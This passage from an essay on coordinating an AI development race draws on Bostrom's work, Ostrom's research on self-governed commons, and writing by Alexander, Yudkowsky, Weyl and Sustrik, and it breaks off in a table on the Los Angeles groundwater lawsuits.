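In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what rival AI projects could do before one of them won. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 guide for an online reading group, summarises the section on collaboration. Bostrom starts from the same race as in the 2013 model and argues that working together should make the projects safer, slow progress enough for people to respond and spread the benefits more evenly.

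In the book, Bostrom favours starting early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. This is difficult because few people yet see the project as important. He therefore proposed a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A later international project might need to work in almost complete isolation, a level of security that he thought barely feasible.

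This is more voluntary than a world government, but as the guide presents it, the principle comes with no inspectors or penalties. The guide's notes liken the race to a tragedy of the commons, except that the winner takes everything, and suggest that academic work on solving such tragedies might be worth trying. That work could have supplied ideas for both. The notes do not name Ostrom, and instead recommend *The Strategy of Conflict*, by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence.

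### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which he regarded as luck.

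Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and they have no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems among themselves. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

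He distinguished four ways in which a technology could do this.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will | Policing that stops them beforehand, in every country |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon first | Global governance that can bind states |
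| Worse global warming | A great many actors each do a little damage | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment destroys the planet although everyone thought it safe | More caution, if less careful actors do not rush in afterwards |

Bostrom grouped an AI race with the safe first strike in a note that cites the published version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

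Bostrom's argument for control starts from the fact that nobody can uninvent a technology. He also thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80.

Reducing the number of willing attackers would lower the risk only modestly, because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving their number is a change of about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere across four powers of ten, the risk falls by about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom estimated a reduction of 5% or 10%.

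Governments may also have little time to respond. Bostrom imagined a blogger explaining how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, which might leave only hours or days. Governments usually need years to negotiate an agreement, build institutions and win over holdout countries. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

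Bostrom concluded that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and that both might have to exist before the danger became visible. He illustrated such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to send the police or a drone. He estimated that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. The global authority could be a set of powerful multilateral institutions or, as far as this argument went, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

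Bostrom did not recommend mass surveillance or world government, and he described the dangers of both. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. A world government could become a "single point of failure" if a harmful ideology captured it, because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. The paper "offers no judgment" on whether such dangers outweigh the benefits, and Bostrom warned readers not to conclude from his brief treatment of the objections that he thought them weak.

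He also suggested ways to make surveillance harder to abuse, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymised recording, and the authorities would see the full version only if at least ten of them thought it warranted investigation. This is close to Ostrom's principle that monitors should be users or answer to them. He proposed starting with modest steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better systems for whistleblowers.

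The paper refers to collective-action problems, global commons and "the very worst kinds of tragedy of the commons". Its reference list has more than seventy entries, including Schelling's work on how mutual fear can start a war, research on social spiders and a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak. Neither Hardin nor Ostrom appears, although the list clearly had room for them and Ostrom had won her Nobel ten years earlier.

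### How much of this applies to an AI race

Bostrom's demand for near-perfect compliance is strictest in his "easy nukes" scenario. He relaxed it for "worse global warming", the scenario closest to Hardin's pasture. Emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Törbel's officials dealt with surplus cows in much the same way.

Bostrom was unsure whether watching private citizens would help with conflicts between powerful states, and he thought it could make matters worse. So the panopticon, the most alarming part of the paper, has little to do with a race among a handful of governments or companies. Controlling such a race requires a reliable agreement among them, which is a smaller task than monitoring 8 billion people. That would change if dangerous AI became cheap enough for anyone to build, because the problem would then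 resemble his "easy nukes" scenario.

Even among a few developers, however, a single failure might be fatal, and Ostrom's methods look weakest in that case. A small first fine makes sense when a first offence does little harm, but it is useless against a developer whose first offence is to release a system that nobody can control.

Her case for local variety has a similar weakness. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) observed that letting many communities experiment does not make an error less likely for any one resource, but does make a disaster for all the resources in a region much less likely. Suppose ten fisheries each have their own rules and an independent 10% chance of collapse. The chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If all ten depended on one set of rules with the same 10% chance of failure, the chance would be one in ten.

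If the fisheries are replaced with ten laboratories, any of which could cause a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, compared with 10% for a single laboratory. The variety that protected the region now increases the danger. Bostrom made the same point in a note, writing that as more people become able to take an action independently, the probability that somebody takes it approaches certainty.

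But the calculation counts against a singleton when the failure is bad government. A single world authority is like the ten fisheries under one set of rules, since one mistake affects everybody. The number of dangerous laboratories can be chosen separately from the number of authorities overseeing them, so a world could have few laboratories and many independent inspectors.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gave the clearest statement of why the commons might be the wrong comparison. Societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons if they learn through experience to act together, but rare catastrophes are a different problem, he argued, because people misperceive and mismanage them. He made the same case in a public lecture of the same title for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. People in the field therefore had access to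 a reason to doubt that lessons from the commons would transfer, though Wiener's distinction is not a reason to leave those lessons unread.

### The folk theorem and the value of a next round

Another objection comes from the folk theorem, a result in game theory about people who play the same game again and again, care enough about the future and can see what the others have done. Roughly, it states that any outcome can be a Nash equilibrium if it gives each player more than he could guarantee himself with everyone else against him.

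In Ostrom's example, two herders each earn 10 a season if both limit their grazing and nothing if both overgraze. Suppose each limits grazing until the other cheats, then overgrazes for ever. A herder who cheats earns 11 once and nothing afterwards. If δ is the chance that another season will follow, a herder who never cheats can expect 10/(1 − δ) in total, which is more than the cheater earns whenever δ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

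A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that Ostrom's observations follow from the folk theorem and that advanced AI makes her solutions much less effective by weakening the players' incentives to deal with one another. Still, the commenter disliked the idea of a singleton and preferred a world with several powers.

The herder example shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose cheating brings a final victory worth 100, after which the winner no longer needs the loser. Honesty is then the better choice only if δ is above 0.9. If the victory is worth 1,000, δ has to be above 0.99.

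The claim that Ostrom's findings follow from the theorem is less convincing. The theorem shows that cooperation can last, but overgrazing can last too, and the theorem doesn't determine which outcome the herders will reach. It also assumes that the herders can see who cheated. Ostrom studied how users reached the better outcome and made cheating visible, usually with penalties far milder than permanent retaliation.

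The commenter's argument about incentives was stronger. Ostrom and colleagues wrote that people are more likely to see a benefit in restricting themselves if they depend on the resource for much of their livelihood. They also thought users must value the resource's future highly. A developer who expects to win outright and then do without the others may meet neither condition.

### One globe and no second chance

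Ostrom and her co-authors listed six reasons why success in villages might not carry over to global commons. There are more people to organise and less shared culture, the resources affect one another, and change is so fast that old lessons lose their value. Treaties bind only the governments that accept them, which lets some hold out for special privileges. Finally, there is only one globe to experiment with, so people who ruin a global resource cannot move elsewhere, as people who ruined a local one once could.

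They admitted that these problems "clearly erode the confidence" with which anyone can build on local successes. They still thought those successes offered starting points, among them institutions at several levels and widely trusted data. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, which Ostrom wrote with the political scientist Michael McGinnis, had earlier argued more boldly that the underlying logic is fundamentally similar at both scales, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar too. That may be true of fisheries and the climate, but the consequences of cheating can differ even when the incentive to cheat is similar.

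A stronger reply is that central authorities make mistakes too. Ostrom and colleagues described satellite evidence from the grasslands where Mongolia, China and Russia meet. Mongolia had let herders keep moving between seasonal pastures under traditional group ownership, while Russia and China had imposed permanent settlements and state-owned collectives. China later divided its pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian section had become degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese section and a tenth of the Mongolian. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that ownership caused the gap.

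The same article has firmer figures from irrigation in Nepal. Farmers at the far end of 97 farmer-run systems achieved an average cropping intensity of 237%, where 200% means using all the land for two full seasons. The average was 182% in 21 government-run systems, even though they had modern concrete and steel intakes. The gap remained after the analysis accounted for system size, land slope and other water sources.

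None of this concerns a technology that could kill billions, but it matters because a world with only one chance to control such a technology may also have only one chance to design the authority that controls it. If trial and error is too dangerous for the laboratories, it is hard to see how a permanent world authority could rely on it.

Ostrom's 2009 World Bank paper, *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, raises a further difficulty for Bostrom's solution. In it, she argued that policies adopted only at the global scale are unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and firms. She also thought that, because of free riding, recommending a single governmental unit was a weak answer to a global collective-action problem. Bostrom wrote that once effective global governance exists, the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority simply forbids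 it. But states would first have to create that authority and submit to it, and each has a reason to let the others go first. Bostrom knew how hard this would be but said he would discuss the difficulties very little.

Ostrom's alternative was polycentric governance, in which many partly independent bodies make decisions at different scales. She developed it further the following year in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. Cities, regions and countries could try different policies and compare the results without waiting for a world treaty. *The Challenge of Climate Change* adds that a global problem usually contains smaller ones. For instance, a city that cuts traffic gets cleaner air as well as lower emissions, so it has a reason to act even if other cities do not.

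AI developers may have similar local reasons to be careful. *Superintelligence 28* quotes the researcher Miles Brundage, who pointed out that customers might reward ethical companies, and that safety and capability might support each other in systems that work closely with people. But the comparison with climate is limited, because a city's emissions cuts help a little whatever other cities do. A careful laboratory does nothing to stop a careless one from causing a catastrophe, unless its care slows the race or gives the others a standard to follow.

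### Stern's design principles for risky technologies

Paul Stern, a researcher in the commons tradition, asked in *Design principles for global commons* (2011) how well Ostrom's eight principles apply to global resources and to the shared hazards of new technology. The paper appeared two years before the first race model. Stern worked at the US National Research Council and had studied energy as a commons problem since the 1970s.

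He began with what makes global problems harder than local ones. Local users can often see the damage they do and suffer from it themselves, whereas people who damage a global resource often do so by accident, and most of the harm may fall on other continents or future generations. Learning from direct experience is barely possible, because some of the damage is irreversible on any human timescale and leaves "no second chance". Despite these difficulties, he found only one principle that did not apply.

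| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Stern's main change or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | Nobody can draw a useful boundary around the users of the atmosphere |
| Rules that fit the place | Possibly | Rules can reflect a known condition, as when a 40-year carbon budget takes account of how long emissions last |
| Collective choice | Yes | Include the range of people with an interest in the outcome, since most users cannot take part |
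| Monitoring | Yes | Monitors must be independent of the users and answer to everyone affected |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Those who cause the harm may be beyond the reach of those who suffer it |
| Conflict resolution | Yes | The parties may share no political system, and some are not yet born |
| Right to organise | Yes | Permission is not enough, so higher authorities should supply knowledge and resources |
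| Nested enterprises | Yes | Higher levels must stop lower ones from pushing their costs onto outsiders |

Stern added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and involve several types of institution. The first two partly replace what villagers learned from experience. When people can't risk ruining a resource to learn how much use it can bear, they need research to find out beforehand, and they need to trust the researchers.

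Stern's change to the monitoring principle is the most useful for AI. In an irrigation system, a farmer who watches his neighbour would himself lose water if the neighbour took too much. AI developers may have a shared interest in hiding risks from the public, so monitoring by developers alone would not be enough. Graduated sanctions remain a problem. They suit emissions that build up over decades, but Stern does not explain in his table how they would deter someone from taking a single irreversible step.

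He also observed that research on pollution, energy and biodiversity mostly assumed that a central authority had to control short-sighted private actors, and that there had been remarkably little communication between that research and Ostrom's. The main exception was work on international agreements, where a world government seemed infeasible, so scholars had to consider how states could govern themselves. If specialists in energy and pollution made so little use of Ostrom's work in the two decades after *Governing the Commons*, it is less surprising that a few philosophers and computer scientists writing about AI missed it too.

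### One shot or many

The strength of the argument from one-shot stakes depends on what counts as a move in the game. Releasing an AI that nobody can stop would be a single irreversible act. Before that, developers hire staff, run tests, buy computers and release weaker systems, and rivals can observe and respond to many of these choices. Brundage noted that several of Bostrom's proposals assume rapid progress. He wrote that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". AI companies have released a long series of systems and have had many chances to learn from one another's failures.

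Even in a repeated game, cooperation is at risk if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. The players then have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when the game will end can keep cooperation going, but δ in the herders' formula falls as developers come to believe that the decisive system is near. Rules would have to be working before then. Bostrom reached much the same view about timing, although he had a more powerful authority in mind.

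The earlier rounds could produce agreed tests for danger, a record of who keeps promises, and inspectors who know the laboratories. A small penalty might suit a late safety report, while the most dangerous step could require permission in advance. The villagers of Yamanoka and Shiwa made a similar distinction between stolen wood and a breached dike.

High stakes are therefore a good reason to change Ostrom's rules before applying them to AI, but they do not justify ignoring her research. It is also unclear whether they explain why Bostrom left her out. He drew on disarmament and climate policy, and noted that the Montreal Protocol had successfully addressed ozone depletion, so he was willing to learn from slower and more forgiving problems. He also left out Hardin, whose call for coercion would have suited his argument. It seems more likely that he treated "tragedy of the commons" as a common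 phrase that needed no source, and had no reason to look up the research behind it.

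## Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky on coordination failure

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published a long essay in July 2014 on why societies keep arrangements that nobody in them likes. He was reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI, published a short book on a similar question in 2017. Both were leading figures among the rationalists, a community that grew up around LessWrong and wanted to reason more carefully, not least about AI.

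Alexander and Yudkowsky wrote for general readers, mostly about recurring everyday problems, so a preference for formal models or a focus on one-time catastrophes would not explain why they passed over Ostrom. They may have distrusted local and informal institutions. If they doubted that neighbours could hold one another to promises, they would have had little reason to read about villages where neighbours did.

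### The lake and the island

Alexander (2014) took the title of *Meditations on Moloch* from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who used the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice for much of what he hated in modern civilisation. Alexander used the name for competition in which people give up something they value to get ahead. Their rivals have to do the same or lose, so in the end nobody is ahead and what they valued is gone. He called this a multipolar trap and listed fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and bad science.

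One example is a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month. When all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and removes a farm's waste, so if every farmer runs one, each earns $700. If a farmer called Steve then switches his off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699 each.

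| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he is $299 better off whatever the others do. His waste costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. Hardin's herdsman faces the same incentive when he decides whether to add a cow. Once more than 300 farmers have switched off their filters, even they earn less than the $700 each farmer made when everyone filtered, but any one of them would lose another $299 by turning his filter back on alone.

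Steve now persuades the others to sign a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who keeps polluting and earns $999. The others see how well he is doing and start to disconnect their filters again.

The lake would have fitted in Ostrom's 1990 book. It is a renewable resource with a known set of users, who depend on it for their income and mainly hurt one another, and 1,000 users is well within the range she studied. A reader of her cases would ask what the pact does about cheats. In Alexander's story it does nothing, and Zvi Mowshowitz likewise wrote in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the fishermen fail because they cannot punish anyone who breaks it. A fine of $300 a month would be enough to deter polluters if inspectors caught all of them, but it would have to be about $600 if they caught only half. If inspections cost each farmer $50 a month, he would still earn $650 instead of nothing.

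Mike never signed, so the farmers would need a court, or some control over access to the lake, to make him pay. But the pact can survive without him. If 600 farmers keep their filters and 400 do not, the 600 earn $300 each. They may resent the other 400, who earn twice as much, but they are better off than if the pact collapsed. Each farmer's decision to stay depends on whether he expects the others to leave if he does.

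Alexander wrote that government could "easily solve" the problem. Ostrom's herder games had been slightly unfair to the state, whereas Alexander's story unfairly favors it by giving the pact no enforcer and assuming that the government makes no mistakes. This may be because he had written the story for an earlier critique of libertarianism, in which the alternatives were government and an unregulated market, and he did not need a third option to make his point.

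In the second example, the outcome depends on which groups survive, not on a decision that someone like Steve could reverse. A few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the island holds 10,000 rats and can feed no more. One sect gives up art to look for food, loses fewer of its young than the others, and gradually replaces them. Any sect that limits its families to two offspring disappears in the same way. Hardin had made the same argument about people who limit their families out of conscience.

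*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil and one of several replies to *Meditations on Moloch*, points out that rats who owned the island in common could agree to limit what they ate and punish those who took more. This is close to Ostrom's view, though the writer reached it through general points about repeated games and social norms. But the rats' rule has to cover the whole island, because a single sect of fast-breeding rats outside the agreement would eventually overwhelm everyone in it. Mike, by contrast, costs each of the other fish farmers $1 a month. An AI race is more like the island than the fish farms if one developer outside an agreement can overtake all those inside.

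### Why Alexander wanted a gardener

Alexander gave four reasons why these traps, though common, have not made life much worse. Resources are sometimes abundant, as when the first animals to find a dead whale on the ocean floor can eat without competing. Physical limits also restrain exploitation, since a slave owner who gives his slaves no food or sleep gets less work out of them. Competition can serve people's wishes, since a coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers. Finally, people can coordinate.

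He supported the second reason with a little research on slavery. The historian John Moes had argued that ancient slave owners often paid slaves or let them buy their freedom, because it is hard to tell whether a slave doing skilled work is slacking. On this account, the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes this, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel. Either way, Alexander had noticed in the history of slavery the problem of monitoring, which was central to Ostrom's work. His essay names neither Ostrom nor Hardin.

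Alexander's writing on coordination is hard to reconcile with a distrust of informal institutions. He reduced government to two ingredients, agreements and a way to enforce them, and observed that many other things have both. By his account, students who shun cheats are running a kind of government. He listed social codes, gentlemen's agreements, guilds, friendships and religions among the institutions that "keep us out of traps by changing our incentives." He warned that the people inside these institutions compete for jobs and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own. But he applied the same warning to governments, where he said politicians keep prison sentences too long because one crime by a released prisoner could end a career.

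Scott Alexander was pessimistic about institutions of every kind, and his view of technology made him more so. Robots need no sleep, and if a machine picks coffee more cheaply than workers do, the plantation no longer has to care what the workers want. He thought beings that can copy themselves could multiply until no resources are left for art or leisure. He also thought coordination fails once someone outside the agreement holds more than half of the force, as a superintelligent AI would.

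Alexander also did not think one well-run community could save itself. It might ban dangerous research and control its businesses, but its neighbours would not, and it would have to join the race, fall behind or spend more and more on defence. Ostrom's villages could partly protect themselves from outsiders by closing the commons to them. Villagers in Törbel did not have to worry that a newcomer would breed a better cow elsewhere and make their pasture worthless, but AI developers do have to worry that a rival elsewhere will make their work worthless. Alexander's objection therefore applies to them with more force than to almost any community in Ostrom's book.

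Alexander thought that more central authority means fewer coordination traps but a greater risk of tyranny. A monarch who has already won every competition could in theory act for the general good, but he could also be a tyrant like Stalin. In practice, as some of the essay's readers objected, a monarch still has to satisfy the generals and officials who keep him in power. Alexander gave only one sentence to the American system, in which several levels of government check one another, and called its features "hacks". That system has something in common with Ostrom's polycentric governance.

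Alexander proposed to escape this choice by putting a "Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligent AI that shares human values. Following Bostrom, he expected that a self-improving AI would pull so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. Such a singleton, if benevolent, could leave people free to pursue art, love and science without being outcompeted for doing so.

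This remedy comes too late for the most important trap, the race to build the gardener itself. The teams in that race are under the same pressure to drop precautions as the fish farmers, and if they can't restrain one another, the winning AI may well have the wrong values. To avoid that, people would have to escape at least one dangerous trap without a gardener, so the hope of a superintelligent solution makes research on agreements among rivals more useful. Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the 2013 race model, admired the essay and wrote in *Moloch* that the Future of Humanity Institute might try to do some research on the idea.

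### Yudkowsky's broken systems

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky borrowed Alexander's image for a chapter called "Moloch's Toolbox". He wanted to know when a person can reasonably believe he has seen something that experts and institutions have missed. He calls a system inadequate if it fails to collect benefits that look cheap and easy to get, such as lives that a better medicine would save. But an outsider may be unable to fix it, because the people inside are already competing hard for something else, such as grants, promotions or votes.

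Yudkowsky sorted the causes into three groups. In the first, the people who make a decision don't benefit from it. In the second, someone has the necessary information, but the person deciding can't get it or can't trust it. In the third, people are stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium. A better arrangement would be just as stable once everybody had moved to it, but nobody can get there alone.

Yudkowsky's main example is the feeding of babies born with too little working bowel, who need nutrition through a vein until their digestive systems grow. Since 1961, the fat in this nutrition had come from soybean oil, which is rich in omega-6 fats and lacks DHA, an omega-3 fat the body uses as a building material. The body can make DHA from another omega-3 fat, but only slowly, and too much omega-6 interferes. Many of the babies developed severe liver damage. Yudkowsky quoted a trial in babies who already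 had liver disease. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and six needed a liver transplant, a combined rate of 37%. Of the 42 who received fish oil, three died and one needed a transplant, a combined rate of just under 10%.

As late as 2012, by his account, only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide the better formula. Nobody could legally sell it across state lines, so a doctor elsewhere who knew it was better could not simply order it. The parents had the most to gain, but they did not write the rules or choose the formula, and few could have known that the type of fat mattered.

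Other systems stay stuck because of what people believe about one another. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, the second part of the chapter as posted online, illustrates this with venture capital. A startup needs several rounds of funding, so an early investor has to guess what later ones will think. He may turn down a company he likes because he expects them to dislike it. They may like it too, and turn it down for the same reason. Unlike Steve, who gains by polluting even when everybody else is honest, the investors would all be happy to change if each knew that the others would. A frank conversation might be enough for them, but the farmers on the lake also need to monitor one another.

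Yudkowsky's advice is mostly for individuals. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he suggested that most people should expect at most two chances in their lives to improve substantially on what their civilisation knows, each taking years of effort. About once a year, they might spend some weeks reading and testing, and combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them. Much more often, they can pick the right side in a dispute between experts. Yudkowsky's example of combining existing ideas was his treatment of his wife's winter depression. A standard light box had not helped, so he filled their home with far brighter lighting, which seemed to work and did not require him to persuade any doctor or regulator.

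This is sensible advice for someone with a dark flat, but it doesn't help a fish farmer much, because he can't clean the lake by himself however well he understands the problem. Ostrom studied groups between the scale of one person and a whole civilisation, made up of a few dozen or a few thousand people who can change their own rules. Several of her design principles seem to address Yudkowsky's three kinds of failure. The users who make the rules also bear the results. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them, so information reaches the people who need it. Regular meetings give everyone a chance to change course together.

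Yudkowsky's harshest criticism in the book was for large official systems such as American health care, rather than local institutions. In the case of the babies, one hospital had found the answer and national rules kept others from using it, which is close to Ostrom's complaint about governments that overrode villagers' rules for their forests. Yudkowsky also wrote that people learn official systems are broken by "reading economists who blog" and listening to friends. If that was how he usually learned about institutions, he could easily have missed Ostrom. Steven Levitt guessed that most academic economists had missed her too, although some blogged about her after her prize.

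### Alexander on *Seeing Like a State*

The best evidence on Alexander's attitude to local institutions is his long review of *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James Scott, which he wrote the same year Yudkowsky's book came out. Scott described how governments rearranged forests, farms and cities to make them easier to tax and control, often with terrible results. Prussian foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of identical spruce, and after a generation the trees grew stunted. Soviet planners moved peasants onto collective farms, and millions starved. Scott argued that the planners had discarded *metis*, the practical knowledge people gain by living and working in a place.

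Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) includes a long quotation in which James C. Scott imagines a village with customary land rights. Every local family may graze animals on the common pasture, up to a limit that depends on the family's size and is tighter in dry years. Families can pass unused grazing rights to other villagers but not to outsiders. Nobody may sell wood from the village forest. The closed membership and limits on animals make this a managed commons much like Törbel's. Alexander presented it as a problem for a king trying to collect taxes, who in Alexander's joke gives up and records every villager as owning "ten land". He did not connect it with his fish farmers, although the villagers had rules for the kind of problem the fish farmers fail to solve.

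Later in the review, Alexander came close to asking for Ostrom's work. James Scott seemed to believe that many people competing with one another would arrive at something better than a central authority could design. Alexander feared they would "destroy everything", and added that he hadn't seen "a careful investigation" of when each outcome happens. Ostrom had spent her career on a large part of that question. She had compared successes and failures to find out what made the difference, and had won a Nobel prize for this work eight years before the review. The resource users she studied did more than compete, since they also met and made rules, but doing so is one of the conditions that separate success from failure.

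Alexander wrote as if he did not know of any research on self-governed commons. If he had known of it and distrusted it, he would have had a reason to mention it and say what was wrong with it. He may have come across Ostrom's name and forgotten it, or known her work and thought it did not count, but the simplest reading is that he was unfamiliar with it. That reading also fits Martin Sustrik's 2018 reply to Alexander and Yudkowsky, which presented Ostrom's cases.

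In the rest of the review, Alexander respected local knowledge without being sentimental about it. He was struck that Tanzanian farmers using traditional methods had sometimes grown more per acre than European colonists using scientific ones. He compared the farmers to his psychiatric patients, who often know that a sedative will keep them awake or that a standard treatment makes them worse, but whose doctors don't listen. He also liked Scott's picture of villages that had run their own affairs for centuries and knew the central government mainly through taxes and wars.

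Alexander was unsure when to trust local knowledge. Parents who refuse vaccines also think they know better than the experts, and Japan's rulers succeeded after 1868 by changing nearly everything at once. James Scott's best examples came from farming and the resettlement of villages, and Alexander couldn't tell how far they applied elsewhere. These doubts are reasonable, and Ostrom shared the underlying caution. Someone with Alexander's doubts might have welcomed her work, because she tried to identify which local arrangements last.

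### The quarrel over technocracy

Glen Weyl, an economist who founded the political reform movement RadicalxChange, accused the rationalists of something like contempt for ordinary people's judgement. Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, defined technocracy as the view that experts chosen on merit should handle most of government and policy. He complained that technocrats see little value in designs the public can understand and evaluate. According to *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, a critical reply posted on LessWrong, he counted the rationalists among the technocrats.

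Alexander answered in January 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He wrote that he was not defending technocracy, a word he thought people used only for policies they disliked, but that he did like evidence-based policy. In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that his knowledge of rationalist views was limited, but he thought Alexander's reply confirmed his concerns. Both men believed they were using the word as James Scott had, so part of their dispute was about how to read a book of his that they both admired.

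Alexander's clearest sign of suspicion towards local decisions came in a discussion of Covid-19. Weyl was surprised that Alexander regarded the technocratic response to the pandemic as a good example. In the discussion that followed, Alexander said it would have been a mistake to leave decisions about quarantine to local choice, perhaps neighbourhood by neighbourhood. This shows distrust of local decisions only in a case where infections cross from one neighbourhood to the next, so a district that refused to quarantine would endanger people who had no say in its choice. Ostrom had limited her 1990 study to users who could not do major harm to outsiders, and nothing in it supports neighbourhood quarantines. The dispute was mainly about experts and the public, and it has little bearing on whether people who share a resource can make and enforce rules.

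Alexander had a more specific reason to look past tradition when the subject was AI. At the end of *Book Review*, he was wary of rationalists who enter fields where other people have built up practical knowledge over centuries. He was more hopeful about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) because no population of Tanzanian peasants had a traditional way of studying it. This is a fair point about the technology, but a much weaker reason to ignore research on how people agree on rules and keep them, because people can do that without centuries of practice. The fishers of Alanya worked out their rota in little more than a decade, and strangers in Ostrom's laboratory agreed on limits, and mostly kept to them, within a single session.

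## The 2018 LessWrong post that set Ostrom against Yudkowsky

Martin Sustrik, who writes the blog 250bpm, thought Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* explained very well how systems get stuck. His main complaint was that it offered no way to free them. He sketched some remedies in a review of the book, then looked for solutions backed by evidence and found Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*. He then wrote *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* (Sustrik, 2018), the clearest early case of a rationalist writer using Ostrom. No earlier LessWrong post about her is easy to find, though there may be passing mentions in comments.

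Much of the post introduces the herder games, the design principles and the old village commons. But Sustrik wanted to know how people move from a bad arrangement to a better one, and the Swiss and Spanish systems are too old to show that. Like Ostrom, he turned to the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, whose users wrote new rules between the 1940s and the 1960s.

### The pumping race

The basins are layers of sand and gravel that hold water from rain and streams. By Ostrom's figures for 1985, an acre-foot (enough water to cover an acre one foot deep) cost about $134 to pump from the ground and $240 to import. The basins also store water for times of peak demand. Each has a safe yield, the average amount that flows in each year. If users take more than that for long enough, the gravel compacts and holds less water. Near the coast, seawater also seeps in and can eventually ruin the whole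 basin.

Pumpers had two reasons to take too much water. Pumping lowered the water level and raised everyone's pumping costs, but each pumper bore only part of the increase he caused. And a neighbour could take any water he left in the ground.

California law gave them a third reason. People who owned land above a basin had a right to share its water. Cities and water companies, which pumped water for use elsewhere, could claim only the surplus. But if a company openly took non-surplus water for five years, it gained a right that outranked the landowners'. If a landowner sued too early, the court might find that there was still a surplus, and the money he spent on the suit would be wasted. If he waited too long, he would already have lost his right. Nobody knew the safe yield or how much the others were pumping, so nobody could tell when to sue. Since rights depended on past use, lawyers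 told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

### How lawsuits made bargaining attractive

The first change came in the Raymond Basin, an inland basin where the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as the other 30 producers combined. Pasadena tried to negotiate a joint cut in the 1930s and failed. In 1937 it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers, and the court asked state engineers to investigate. In 1943 the engineers put the safe yield at 21,900 acre-feet a year and pumping at 29,400. The difference is 7,500, but Ostrom's book gives it as 8,500. Sustrik's statement that pumping exceeded replenishment by 38% seems to rest on her figure, since a difference of 7,500 would make it 34%.

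The lawsuit meant that if talks failed, a judge would decide who had to cut back, whereas before, the pumping race would have continued. Nobody could predict whom the judge would favour. Ostrom illustrated the choice with rounded figures, in acre-feet a year.

| Outcome | Landowners | Cities and water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
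| Judge favours the cities and companies | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts in proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

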